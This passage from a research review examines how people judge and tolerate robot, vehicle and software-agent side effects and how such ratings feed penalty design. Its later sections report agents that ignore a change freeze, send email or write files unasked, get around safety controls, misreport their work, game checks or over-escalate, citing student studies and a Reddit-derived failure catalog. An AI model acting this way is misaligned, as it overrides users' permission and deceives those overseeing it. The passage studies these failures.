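| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether people became ill | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) |
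| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 |

What Jarvis knew was by far the most important factor. Going from no illness to widespread serious illness, about as large a difference in damage as a survey could describe, had a small effect on wrongness ratings and no clear overall effect on blame ratings. A penalty learned from either rating would mostly reflect what people thought Jarvis knew.

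The difference between humans and machines was small by comparison. Participants thought the act equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot performed it. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company in three of the four situations. They were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the human did, and they did not switch to weaker wording, such as "had information", when the researchers offered it.

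The experiment shows that people apply one of the main factors in Knobe's effect, foreknowledge of harm, to a robot much as they do to a person. It does not fully test the effect on machines, because no version had a helpful side effect.

Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that people blamed the robot less when the pollution made residents ill than when it did no harm. The researchers called this the inverse outcome effect. One suggested explanation is that serious harm prompts people to look for a responsible human, whereas they can blame a robot freely when nothing is at stake. The researchers also suggested that people use blame to teach, and want to correct the robot after a near miss but whoever deployed it after a disaster.

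In a preprint of the paper, Stuart and Kneer warned that a robot trained on such feedback could learn to prefer situations where it knowingly runs a higher risk of hurting people. But the evidence for the effect is weak. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

It also failed to reappear in Kneer and Stuart's experiment with 347 people. Here Jarvis was always a robot that was aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertilizer anyway. Whether anybody became ill made no significant difference to the blame it received (p = 0.42). The researchers varied the robot's abilities instead:

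- A basic robot had concepts such as "potato" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health".
- An intermediate robot had those concepts too, could converse, and could form and test hypotheses about what people think.
- An advanced robot also had something analogous to emotions.

Participants blamed the basic robot much less than the other two robots (partial eta squared 0.131) and agreed much less that it knew it was putting people's health at risk (0.347). They had all read that Jarvis was aware of the risk, so the description of its other abilities must have changed how they understood "aware". Adding artificial emotions made no further difference. Participants rated the act about equally wrong for all three robots, which confirms that wrongness and blame can vary independently.

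Kneer and Stuart also asked about the farming company that used the robot. Participants thought the company more reckless, and its decision more wrong, when it had put the basic robot in charge. The researchers concluded that people shift blame from a company to its machine as the machine becomes more sophisticated. Their wrongness results support this better than their blame results, because the effect on the company's blame narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). People making the same complaint could therefore be objecting to something the robot might do differently if it is sophisticated, but to the company's decision to use it if it is basic.

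### Outcomes or intentions

A larger body of evidence seems to contradict these two experiments. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compares how people in the United States reacted to the same scenarios when the main actor was a human or a machine. The book draws on more than 80 randomized experiments, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). Its main conclusion is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

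Participants rated harm, intention and wrongness, and the researchers modeled how wrongness depended on the other two. Wrongness rose mainly with perceived harm for machines, but with harm multiplied by perceived intention for humans. Suppose an accident and a deliberate act both score 6 for harm, but the accident scores 1 for intention and the deliberate act scores 6. If a human performed them, the products are 6 and 36, so the accident seems far less wrong. If a machine performed them, mainly the harm score counts, so the two acts seem about equally wrong. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* uses this model to explain why people judge machines more harshly in accidents. In scenarios about fairness, however, people judged humans a little more harshly, according to 2022 slides from ANITI, the AI institute in Toulouse where Hidalgo held a chair.

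Stuart and Kneer found that ratings of Jarvis the robot depended much more on what it knew than on whether residents became ill, which suggests that people don't judge machines by outcomes alone. Their results may differ from Hidalgo's because of the methods. Hidalgo's model relates wrongness to the harm that each participant perceived, across many scenarios, and someone who already disapproves of an act may perceive more harm in it. Stuart and Kneer changed the outcome within a single scenario, which gives better evidence of cause but covers only one kind of harm. They also told participants explicitly what the robot knew. Without that information, people may have little except the damage on which to base their judgment.

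The results of two studies by Maartje de Graaf and Malle fall between these positions. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the studies had 126 and 239 participants. People read about everyday behavior by either a human or a robot and rated how desirable, intentional and surprising it was. In one example, a nurse brings tea to a man with high blood pressure who had asked for a second cup of coffee. People judged some behaviors similarly whether a human or a robot performed them, but judged others differently. No single adjustment for the agent being a robot would therefore suit every kind of side effect.

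The differences are also hard to reproduce without asking people. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-4, a 2023 language model much weaker than current ones. Its desirability ratings for robots correlated strongly with people's (0.86), but its estimates of how much a behavior's desirability changed when a robot performed it barely did (0.20). It also tended to rate behaviors more favorably than people did.

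### How wording enters the penalty

People who label side effects often work from descriptions, and descriptions of the same damage can imply different things about the agent. For example, if a robot dirties a rug, one person might write that it drove over the rug, and another that it detected the rug and drove over it anyway.

Suppose the designer averages the labels as in the earlier rug example, counting each "unacceptable" as 5 and every other label as 0, and the robot takes the detour only if this average penalty is above 2. If 30 of 100 people label the first report "unacceptable", the penalty is 1.5 and the robot drives over the rug. If 60 give the second report that label, the penalty is 3 and the robot goes around. These numbers are invented, but knowledge had a large effect in Stuart and Kneer's experiment. A designer who had not compared the two wordings would not know that the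 choice of words had determined the route.

A constant bias would do limited harm, because it would raise every penalty by the same amount. The greater danger is that some descriptions imply knowledge and others don't. As a simple model, suppose

rating = damage + k·K

where K is 1 if the description implies that the agent knew of the risk and 0 if it does not, and k is the extra severity that people add for knowledge. Let k be 2. A broken vase with a damage score of 4 and no sign of knowledge gets a rating of 4. A dirty rug with a damage score of 3, which the robot had detected, gets a rating of 5. The agent would learn to protect the rug at the expense of the vase.

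This problem is especially likely with software agents because they leave written records, whereas a robot that scratches a wall usually leaves only the scratch. For example, someone who reads that the Replit agent ignored a freeze on changes learns something about its instructions but not how much data the founder lost.

Training can also change whether it is accurate to say that the agent knew about a side effect. Under the narrow definition, a side effect is missing from the agent's model, so the agent does not know about it and people should judge it leniently. Once the agent has learned a penalty for dirty rugs, it may still cross one because its slack is too small for the detour. An honest report would then include that the agent had the relevant information. If people respond as they did to Jarvis, their labels will become harsher even though the agent is doing the same damage for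 the same task.

This argument has a gap. Neither Jarvis experiment included a question about how much damage the pollution had done, so neither shows that knowledge changes a severity label when the question is strictly about damage. People may be able to judge damage separately from blame if asked. The simplest precaution is to ask separate questions about the damage, the wrongness of the act and the blame, and to calculate the penalty from the damage ratings alone. The damage question can describe only the state of the rug, without mentioning the agent.

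A designer who has to mention the agent can measure the effect of the wording by telling half the labelers that the agent knew of the risk and the other half that it did not. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is an estimate of k, which the designer can subtract. That estimate would hold only for similar agents. Participants took the same statement about a 20% risk less seriously when the robot had no concept of human health, so k is likely to grow as descriptions make agents sound more capable.

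## What people tolerate from household robots and self-driving cars

People often put up with side effects they dislike. The owner of a cleaning robot may find a wet wall annoying but keep the robot because it cleans the floor. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people about cases like this, asking more directly than most researchers have how much people will accept from household robots and self-driving cars. They presented the results in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Nobody appears to have published a replication, but other researchers have since questioned people who rode in real driverless vehicles, and the riders' answers provide a partial check on the survey's results.

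### The 2021 survey

The researchers recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and used a preliminary questionnaire to assess their familiarity with AI and their English. They invited 300 of them, all over 30, to complete two surveys, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein justify the age limit by citing earlier research suggesting that Mechanical Turk workers over 30 were less likely to game the system. The researchers discarded incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, which would remove the fastest random clickers but not people who answered carelessly at a slower pace.

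In the household survey, a robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The self-driving car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and slammed on the brakes at stop signs, which jerked the passengers. The researchers hoped to get reliable answers about overall attitudes, so they chose scenarios that people from diverse backgrounds could understand. The two settings also resembled the simulations they were using to test their algorithms.

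Saisubramanian and Zilberstein analyzed 180 valid survey responses for each setting, while Saisubramanian's slides list 183. The data appear to be the same, since both accounts describe 500 recruits, 300 invitations and identical side effects. Perhaps the researchers excluded three more responses from each survey. The published percentages fit the smaller number, because 76.66% is 138 people out of 180 but is not a whole number of people out of 183. Adding three responses would change the tolerance percentages by less than 1.5 points.

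| Result | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (wet wall) | 87.77% (bumpy ride), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Mean tolerance score, from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
| Gave a score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may fall if the side effects continue | 34.44% | 42.78% |
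| Would help prevent the side effect | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
| Of those, would pay for the item | 64.39% ($10) | 62.04% ($50) |

Whether respondents tolerated the self-driving car's side effects depended heavily on the side effect. At least 55 of the 180 accepted the bumps but not the hard braking. With 180 respondents, the share who accepted hard braking has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so similar people could be evenly split on whether it is acceptable.

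The tolerance scores don't always match people's answers about specific side effects. In the household survey, 138 people were willing to tolerate the wet wall, but only 119 gave a score of 3 or more, so at least 19 of the willing rated their tolerance at 1 or 2. The answer options may partly explain this. Saisubramanian's slides list them as low, medium and high tolerance, and if the researchers counted both medium and high as willing, the 76.66% who were willing to tolerate the wet wall include people with reservations. The mismatch is reversed for hard braking, which at least 32 people refused to tolerate despite giving the car a score of 3 or more. A designer couldn't tell from the car's score alone which side effect to fix first.

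Many people's tolerance was also conditional. On the trust question, respondents could answer that their trust was unaffected, that it would suffer if the system did not adapt over time, or that they did not trust the system to be capable. About 13% of household respondents and 7% of car respondents apparently chose the last answer. Of the 138 people who would tolerate the wet wall, at least 44 did not say that their trust was unaffected. Some of them would presumably accept a wet wall for now on the condition that the robot eventually stopped wetting it.

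### One threshold for everybody

The confidence intervals in the table are narrow, which could give the impression that people largely agreed. But they show how precisely the researchers estimated the average, not how similar the respondents were. The standard deviation measures the spread of individual scores, and it can be recovered from the interval. For a sample of n people with standard deviation s, the half-width of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 × s / √n, so

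s = half-width × √n / 1.96

For the household robot this gives 0.197 × √180 / 1.96 ≈ 1.35, and for the car 0.166 × √180 / 1.96 ≈ 1.14. Using 183 responses instead of 180 would add only about 0.01 to each.

These are large spreads for a five-point scale. If equal numbers of people had chosen each score from 1 to 5, the standard deviation would have been 1.41, barely more than the household robot's 1.35. Two household respondents picked at random would typically differ by about 1.9 points (1.35 × √2), nearly half the scale's four-point range.

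If a manufacturer let every robot make as much mess as a person with a score of 3 would accept, about a third of owners would get more mess than they wanted, since 61 of the 180 household respondents (34%) in the survey gave a lower score. For owners with a score of 4 or 5, the robot would take detours to prevent messes they didn't mind. Lowering the threshold would help the first group but slow the robot for the second. The average score of 3.06 doesn't help much in choosing a threshold, because it would be about the same if everyone had answered 3.

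Some of this spread may not be real disagreement, because some people avoid the ends of any scale and others answer carelessly. The researchers would have had to question the same people twice to estimate how much of it was noise. Still, a designer can't assume it was all noise, and the 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues allows each user a separate tolerance value.

For cars, one value per person may not be enough. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) tested people in a driving simulator on rural roads with different weather and traffic. Participants' own driving style affected how comfortable and safe they felt with the automated driving, but weather and oncoming traffic also affected how relaxed they were and how much they trusted the car. A passenger may want more caution in rain than in sunshine, so a preference the car learned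 in dry weather could be wrong when it rains.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

If people disagree about how careful a robot should be, one solution is to let each owner make small changes to the robot's surroundings so that it causes fewer side effects while doing the same task. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. For example, an owner might cover a rug with a protective sheet, roll it up, or move a vase to a corner.

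The procedure has several steps. The robot plans its best route and shows the owner some examples. The owner estimates the penalty for the side effects and, if it exceeds their tolerance, picks the change with the greatest net benefit:

net benefit = (penalty before the change − penalty after it) − cost of the change

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer finish its task within its slack, or if the side effects don't decrease, the owner undoes the change and tries another.

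In the earlier rug example, the straight route had two moves over the rug at a penalty of 5 each, for a total of 10. A sheet that kept the rug clean would reduce the penalty to 0. If the trouble of laying the sheet counted as a penalty of 3, the net benefit would be 7. The robot would also keep its ten-move route instead of taking the fourteen-move detour, so it would use none of its slack.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein see several advantages in changing the robot's surroundings, for example by covering a rug with a protective sheet. A robot whose model omits rugs may be unable to learn about them from feedback, and most owners can't edit the model. If rugs cover the whole floor, the robot can't learn a route that avoids them, but a sheet will still protect them. Companies already adapt buildings to their machines. Amazon, for example, improved the performance of its warehouse robots by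 covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air-conditioning units to blow sideways.

A householder may be less obliging than a warehouse operator, which is why the researchers asked. For the household robot, 74.45% of respondents were willing to put a protective sheet on the surface. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. (The second figure is slightly off, since 92.5% of 180 is 166.5 people.)

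Many people who would tolerate a side effect would also take steps to prevent it. Of the 180 people in the household survey, 138 said they would tolerate the wet wall and 134 said they would lay a sheet to prevent it, so at least 92, just over half, must have said both. By the same reasoning, at least 80% of the car respondents would both tolerate a bumpy ride and install the sensor. Willingness to tolerate an effect therefore doesn't imply indifference to it. A robot that gave wet walls a penalty of zero because most people "tolerate" them would ignore a nuisance that many of those people would go to some trouble to prevent.

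Fewer people were willing to pay. Of those who would use the sheet, 64.39% (about 48% of all respondents) would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer did not supply it. About 57% of all respondents would buy the $50 sensor, assuming that the published 62.04% also refers only to people willing to install it. These are the only answers in the survey tied to a recognizable unit, dollars. Somebody who would really spend $10 on the sheet must value dry walls at $10 or more over the life of the sheet, or at least 19 cents per cleaning if the robot cleans once a week and the sheet lasts a year. But the purchases were hypothetical, and people sometimes say they would pay more than they actually would.

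The respondents were also willing to help in other ways, such as giving the system feedback or marking out areas where it could operate safely. Saisubramanian's slides describe feedback as the simplest form of interaction, but don't give percentages for it or indicate how often people would be willing to provide it. Someone willing to correct a robot now and then might not be willing to label hundreds of its actions.

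The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues cites the CHI study as showing that users are "generally willing" to make minor changes to their environment. This fairly summarizes what people said they would do, but the study does not establish how many would keep laying the sheet over repeated cleanings. The car result is weaker support than it looks, because the sensor changes how the car drives, not the road. Filling potholes or lowering the speed limit would more clearly count as environment shaping, but an individual passenger can do neither.

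### Accepting a slower robot or car

The quantity a planner most needs from a survey like this one is slack, the task performance a person will give up for fewer side effects. Saisubramanian reports in slides that respondents were generally willing to let an agent take a longer route. They were more positive about the car than the household robot, and Saisubramanian suggests this was because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps.

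The result supports the basic assumption that people will accept some delay, but it doesn't include a percentage or a length of detour, so it doesn't help anyone set the slack. In the rug example, a slack of 3 sends the robot over the rug and a slack of 4 sends it around, and "generally willing" is compatible with both. The 2022 paper suggests an upper limit with a hypothetical robot that takes ten times longer to avoid the rug, in which case the owner might prefer some dirt. That guess is plausible, but it leaves a wide range of smaller delays unresolved.

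The pothole sensor provides indirect evidence, because it smooths the ride by slowing the car down. The 92.5% of respondents who would install it were therefore accepting a slower ride. But they were asked whether they would install the device, and may have been thinking about the smooth ride without considering the lost time.

Few respondents to the 2021 survey could have answered from experience. Since then, driverless taxis (robotaxis) have become an ordinary service in some cities. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had taken a robotaxi in China within the previous six months, and took 22 rides themselves. Their interviewees were 19 to 29 years old, an age group that the 2021 survey left out.

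Many of these passengers found the cars too cautious. One reported that a car kept letting others go first and stood still for more than 30 minutes. Another said that a taxi driver might make an illegal U-turn to save time, while a robotaxi drives perhaps another kilometer to make a legal one. This passenger did not think the car was wrong to follow the rules, but noticed that this made trips longer for passengers, and wanted it to bend the rules slightly when it was safe. A third passenger said that nobody in a hurry would choose a robotaxi.

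The passenger who complained about U-turns also wanted a choice of driving modes, including a faster one for people in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers. In planning terms, the passenger would choose the slack before each trip. The same person could then accept a long, smooth journey on Sunday and a bumpy shortcut on Monday without being inconsistent. A survey that records a single tolerance score for each person would miss this variation between trips.

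One interviewee had taken more than 100 rides and another 67, but repeated use doesn't by itself show tolerance, because price was a major reason for riding. One passenger compared a taxi fare of about 30 yuan with 7 or 8 yuan for Apollo Go. At that price, a passenger might accept a delay that would be intolerable at full fare. Deng and He did not compare passengers who paid different fares, so their study can't show how much people's tolerance depends on the low price. They also recruited only people who had used a robotaxi recently, which would exclude anyone who gave up on them a year earlier.

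Passengers' experiences also suggest that an agent can't always trade time for comfort. One passenger in Wuhan said that other drivers there often fail to give way, so the robotaxi brakes hard whenever they change lanes or overtake. Other interviewees made similar complaints. The car's caution both slowed their trips and jolted them. In the rug example, the robot takes four extra moves to keep the rug clean. But a car that takes longer to reduce danger on the road may make its passengers less comfortable, and a planner that adds all side effects into a single total would hide who gains and who loses.

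Deng and He do not count how many passengers complained about braking or delay, and 18 interviewees are too few to give a reliable estimate. Some of them felt safer in robotaxis because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law, so for them the same behavior was a reason to ride.

### The limits of "not safety-critical"

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein concluded that users will generally tolerate side effects that are neither severe nor safety-critical, though they would still like as few of them as possible. The survey suggests that manufacturers cannot fix only the safety-critical side effects and assume users will tolerate the rest. Of the 180 respondents, 77 would not tolerate hard braking, which the researchers considered relatively severe but not safety-critical.

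The simpler version of the rule could still be correct if those 77 people thought hard braking was dangerous. They may have been right, because a car that stops suddenly is more likely to be hit from behind. In that case, the researchers were wrong to class hard braking as safe. But a rule that depends on what each passenger considers dangerous is of little use to an engineer, who would have to ask the passengers before applying it.

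The household survey tests the rule even less, since water on a wall is about as mild as a side effect can be. Oregon State University's repository of real cases includes a robot vacuum that ran over dog feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the room. The robot completed its task and put nobody in immediate danger, so by the simpler rule people should tolerate it, but a survey about it would probably have produced a figure well below 76.66%. The 2021 overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues places many side effects between the trivial and the dangerous. In that range, the survey covers little besides hard braking, on which respondents were nearly evenly divided.

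The overview also suggests that users may accept a system as it is once they learn a side effect is unavoidable. If so, part of the tolerance in the survey could reflect what respondents assumed about the alternatives. Someone who thinks all cleaning robots splash may tolerate a wet wall, but become much less patient after learning that some robots don't. The researchers could have tested this by telling half of the respondents that the robot could avoid the wall.

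In all three scenarios, the user received both the benefit and the harm. People may judge differently when they get only the harm. In the overview's example of a car that splashes pedestrians, the passenger arrives early and a stranger gets wet. A manufacturer that surveyed only its customers would learn how much splashing passengers tolerate, but not how much pedestrians do.

The surveys' age limit may well have reduced careless answers, but it also means the results describe only people over 30. Of the 300 people invited, 60% provided valid responses for each survey, and the published accounts do not separate those who never replied from those whose answers the researchers rejected. People who do paid tasks online may also be unusually comfortable with technology, which could affect their answers. A study of a self-driving shuttle in Florida found that people with a strong interest in new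 technology were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to feel very comfortable riding in it.

### Before and after a real ride

The shuttle study also tests whether people can predict their own reactions. In *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) questioned 161 people in Dunedin, Florida, between May and July 2022. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, though an attendant was always on board. It followed a 1,600-meter loop on public roads at no more than 20 kilometers per hour. Participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale before boarding or in the first few minutes of the ride, and again after riding for at least ten minutes. Each time, they answered as a rider, as a pedestrian near the shuttle, and as a driver sharing the road with it. A research assistant on board counted the emergency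 stops.

Attitudes before the ride were a poor guide to attitudes afterward. For each of the three roles (rider, driver and pedestrian), a single statistical model could not account for both sets of answers. Before riding, more people were uncomfortable with walking or driving near the shuttle than with riding in it. After riding, more were uncomfortable as riders or drivers than as pedestrians. Long and colleagues think the shuttle's sensitive collision avoidance may explain this. People could see that it stopped readily for obstacles, which is reassuring to pedestrians, but each sudden stop jolted the people inside and increased the risk that a vehicle behind would hit the shuttle.

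An uncomfortable ride tended to worsen people's attitudes, and abrupt braking had the greatest effect when they answered as drivers. This fits the suspicion that some of the 77 people who refused to tolerate hard braking in the 2021 survey were worried about a collision. It also suggests that a survey of passengers would underestimate objections to hard braking, because people in the car behind may be the most concerned about it.

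Participants rode in the shuttle and then answered as if they were drivers following it, so the strongest result concerns a situation they had only imagined. The shuttle may also have braked more often in heavy traffic, which could have made the ride unpleasant for other reasons. Comfort differs from tolerance, since a person can find a bus uncomfortable and still take it every day. Even so, these participants judged braking they had felt, while the 2021 respondents judged a one-sentence description of it.

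The study also found that, before the ride, people who commuted for more than 30 minutes were about 22 percentage points more likely than others to expect it to be uncomfortable. Long and colleagues suggest that the shuttle's low speed may have put them off. If they are right, people who already spend a lot of time traveling tolerate less delay, and a manufacturer could predict some of the variation in tolerance from facts about its customers' lives. But the researchers did not ask participants to explain their answers, and the low speed is only one possible explanation.

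### Living with a household robot

There is less comparable evidence for household robots. Schneiders et al. (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, noted that human–computer interaction research had paid surprisingly little attention to automation in domestic robots, even though many of them are built to automate chores such as vacuuming and mowing the lawn. Respondents in the 2021 survey did not live with the robot they were judging.

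People may mind a robot's faults less the longer they live with them. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), participants reacted less strongly to a robot's errors as they saw more of them. The researchers thought this might indicate either acceptance or resignation. The difference matters to manufacturers because a resigned owner may buy a different robot next time.

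*Robots in the Wild* reports a six-month study of 30 households that were given Roomba vacuuming robots, with 149 home visits in total. The study aimed to get past first impressions, since people may behave differently while a product is new. It also needed ways to learn about routines that participants were no longer fully aware of. Such routines would complicate any survey of experienced owners. Someone who has lifted the same rug out of the robot's way every week for months may no longer think of it as work, and could honestly report that the robot causes no trouble.

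## What people tolerate from software agents

Owners can find most of a household robot's side effects by looking around the house. A software agent that works on files, accounts and messages may leave no trace for them to find. For example, it might open a private folder while looking for a bill without changing any files. Its side effects can also reach people who never agreed to deal with an agent, such as someone who receives a message it sent by mistake.

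Users may also object to an action that did no damage, because they had not permitted it. This objection is rare with a floor-cleaning robot, whose owner has in effect permitted nearly everything it can do. A software agent can often do whatever its user can do on the same computer, and few users list in advance what they would allow.

### Five tasks for an agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how students at Virginia Tech reacted when an agent acted for them. They first surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science. Of the 64, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control with some assistance, and only 6% preferred to delegate fully. The researchers then chose 20 computer science undergraduates for individual sessions of about 45 minutes. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that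 could take as many kinds of action as the one in the study.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can run commands, browse the web, write files and send messages. Each student used it for five tasks in a fixed order, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The privacy, stakes and reversibility columns show how the researchers classified the tasks.

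| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
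| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. They also wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. Their ratings for asking first had a mean of 4.65 and a standard deviation of 0.81, which 20 people could produce only with sixteen 5s, two 4s, one 3 and one 2.

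Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could lower a student's grade, but people trusted an agent with that task about as much as with the easy ones. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough.

The evidence on irreversibility is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers classed the submission check as irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before submitting anything. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent itself did something irreversible, and also the only one that involved another person. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered most. They also had no task with a high privacy risk, so the study provides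 little evidence about privacy.

### Wrong output or overstepped permission

Students also described the most confusing or risky part of each task. For the email, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without approval.

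The ratings support this account, with some reservations. The email task had the lowest success score of the five, so some of the lost trust could reflect a weaker result. But the score might also have fallen because students disliked how the agent sent the email. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare this agent with one that shows a draft first. Because they asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of the task, the unanimous answer identifies where students saw the risk without measuring how much it bothered them.

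An agent oversteps its permission when it does something its user has not authorized, whether or not damage follows. The clearest example in the study came from the schedule task, where the agent showed the schedule on the screen and also wrote it to a file. Nobody had asked for the file, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One student complained that the agent had not mentioned it. In the tuition task, several students noted that the agent had read unrelated financial documents, although this left no trace in the documents.

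The email is a harder case because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought a person should have reviewed it first, in case there was something to add or leave out. The task called for sending the email, but doing so also took away the student's chance to change it, an undesired effect that the agent could have avoided by showing the draft first.

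A designer who based the penalty on damage ratings alone, the precaution suggested earlier for keeping blame out of the labels, would learn very little from these cases. One remedy is to include the user's approval in the description of the agent's situation and charge for acting without it:

penalty = damage + u·(1 − g)

Here g is 1 if the user has approved the action and 0 if not, and u is the penalty for acting without approval. Suppose an email does no damage, u is 5, and the penalty for interrupting the user is 1. The agent asks before sending, because the total penalty is then 1 instead of 5.

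Another designer might apply the penalty u only when the user would have refused. If there is a 10% chance of that, sending the email without asking has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than the penalty for interrupting, so the agent sends it. The students' answers support the first rule. The students wanted the agent to ask about an email that most of them found acceptable, and at least one of them had explicitly requested it.

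Frequent questions would soon annoy users, so Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting users set rules for each type of action. For example, a user could have the agent always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. They warn that people may allow or block everything if the settings are too complicated.

A study of twenty students at one university cannot show how common these reactions are among other users. The researchers argue that less technical people would be at least as cautious, and that a real email would have provoked a stronger reaction than one sent to a test account. Both are plausible, but some of the students' alarm may have been surprise, because they were seeing the agent send an email for the first time. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email always followed a harmless file search. The result also comes from only one version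 of one agent, which did not show messages for approval before sending them.

### A catalog of delegation failures

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied users' own complaints, whereas the students had judged a handful of actions arranged by researchers. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools. They looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and excluded general complaints, service outages and simple lack of ability.

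One researcher read posts from each community until finding 15 that described such a failure, and the team sorted the resulting 120 posts into categories. The team then used a language model to search larger and larger samples for failures that fit none of the categories, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This added six categories, for a total of 23. Finally, a language model applied the categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts.

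The researchers tested the model on 95 posts that two of them had labeled independently (average kappa 0.71). At the confidence level they chose, 95% of the model's labels were correct on average, but the model found only about two-thirds of the failures the humans had identified.

Mittal and colleagues do not separate side effects from task failures, but their definitions and examples allow a rough division. The last column of the table concerns a penalty for damage. None of these failures involves dirty rugs or broken vases, so damage here means the nearest software equivalent, which is deleting, overwriting or corrupting data that the task did not require the agent to change.

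| Category | What the agent does | Share of reported failures | Would a data-damage penalty register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side effects** | | | |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% | Yes, if it changes files |
| Under-escalation | Takes a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Only if the step destroys or alters data |
| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% | No |
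| Over-positivity | Flatters or apologizes too much | 1.3% | No |
| Security circumvention | Gets around a safety control | 1.3% | Only damage done afterward |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should proceed | 1.2% | No |
| Role boundary violation | Acts when told only to plan or advise | 0.8% | Yes, if it changes files |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Gives other agents unapproved work or access | 0.6% | No |
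| **Either, depending on the case** | | | |
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without progress | 15.4% | No |
| Instruction violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Sometimes |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the agreed plan | 11.5% | Sometimes |
| Resource inefficiency | Wastes time or money | 9.1% | No |
| Environment adaptation failure | Sticks to a plan after conditions change | 0.5% | Sometimes |
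| **Task failures** | | | |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports work it did not do | 10.3% | No |
| Premature termination | Stops before finishing | 4.5% | No |
| Confidence miscalibration | Sounds surer than it should | 3.6% | No |
| Environment misrepresentation | Misstates what exists or its condition | 3.2% | No |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Misstates what tools it has | 3.1% | No |
| Deceptive optimization | Passes a check but misses the goal | 1.9% | No |
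| Planning failure | Makes an unsuitable plan | 1.8% | No |
| Agreement bias | Gives in to a mistaken user | 1.4% | No |
| Reference misrepresentation | Points to a source that does not support it | 0.8% | No |
| Self-evaluation bias | Grades its own work too kindly | 0.5% | No |

On this division, side effects make up about 19% of the reported failures, task failures make up 31%, and the remaining half fall into categories that could be either. Some of the placements are debatable. An agent that runs for half an hour and produces nothing has failed at its task, but if it also uses up the day's allowance, it has a side effect on the user's other work. An agent that ignores an instruction to run tests first may only have done its job badly, whereas one that changes files it was told to leave alone has caused a side effect.

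False reports count here as task failures because an accurate account is part of the job, although they can also hide side effects.

Several categories fit only the broader definition of a side effect. The narrow definition covers only effects missing from the agent's model, but an agent that removes a restriction on a file, for example, must have some information about that restriction.

### How experienced users judged the failures

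In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who already delegated work to agents. They had invited 120, chosen at random from 273 eligible volunteers. About two-thirds of the respondents were aged 25 to 34, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and most used agents at least once a day.

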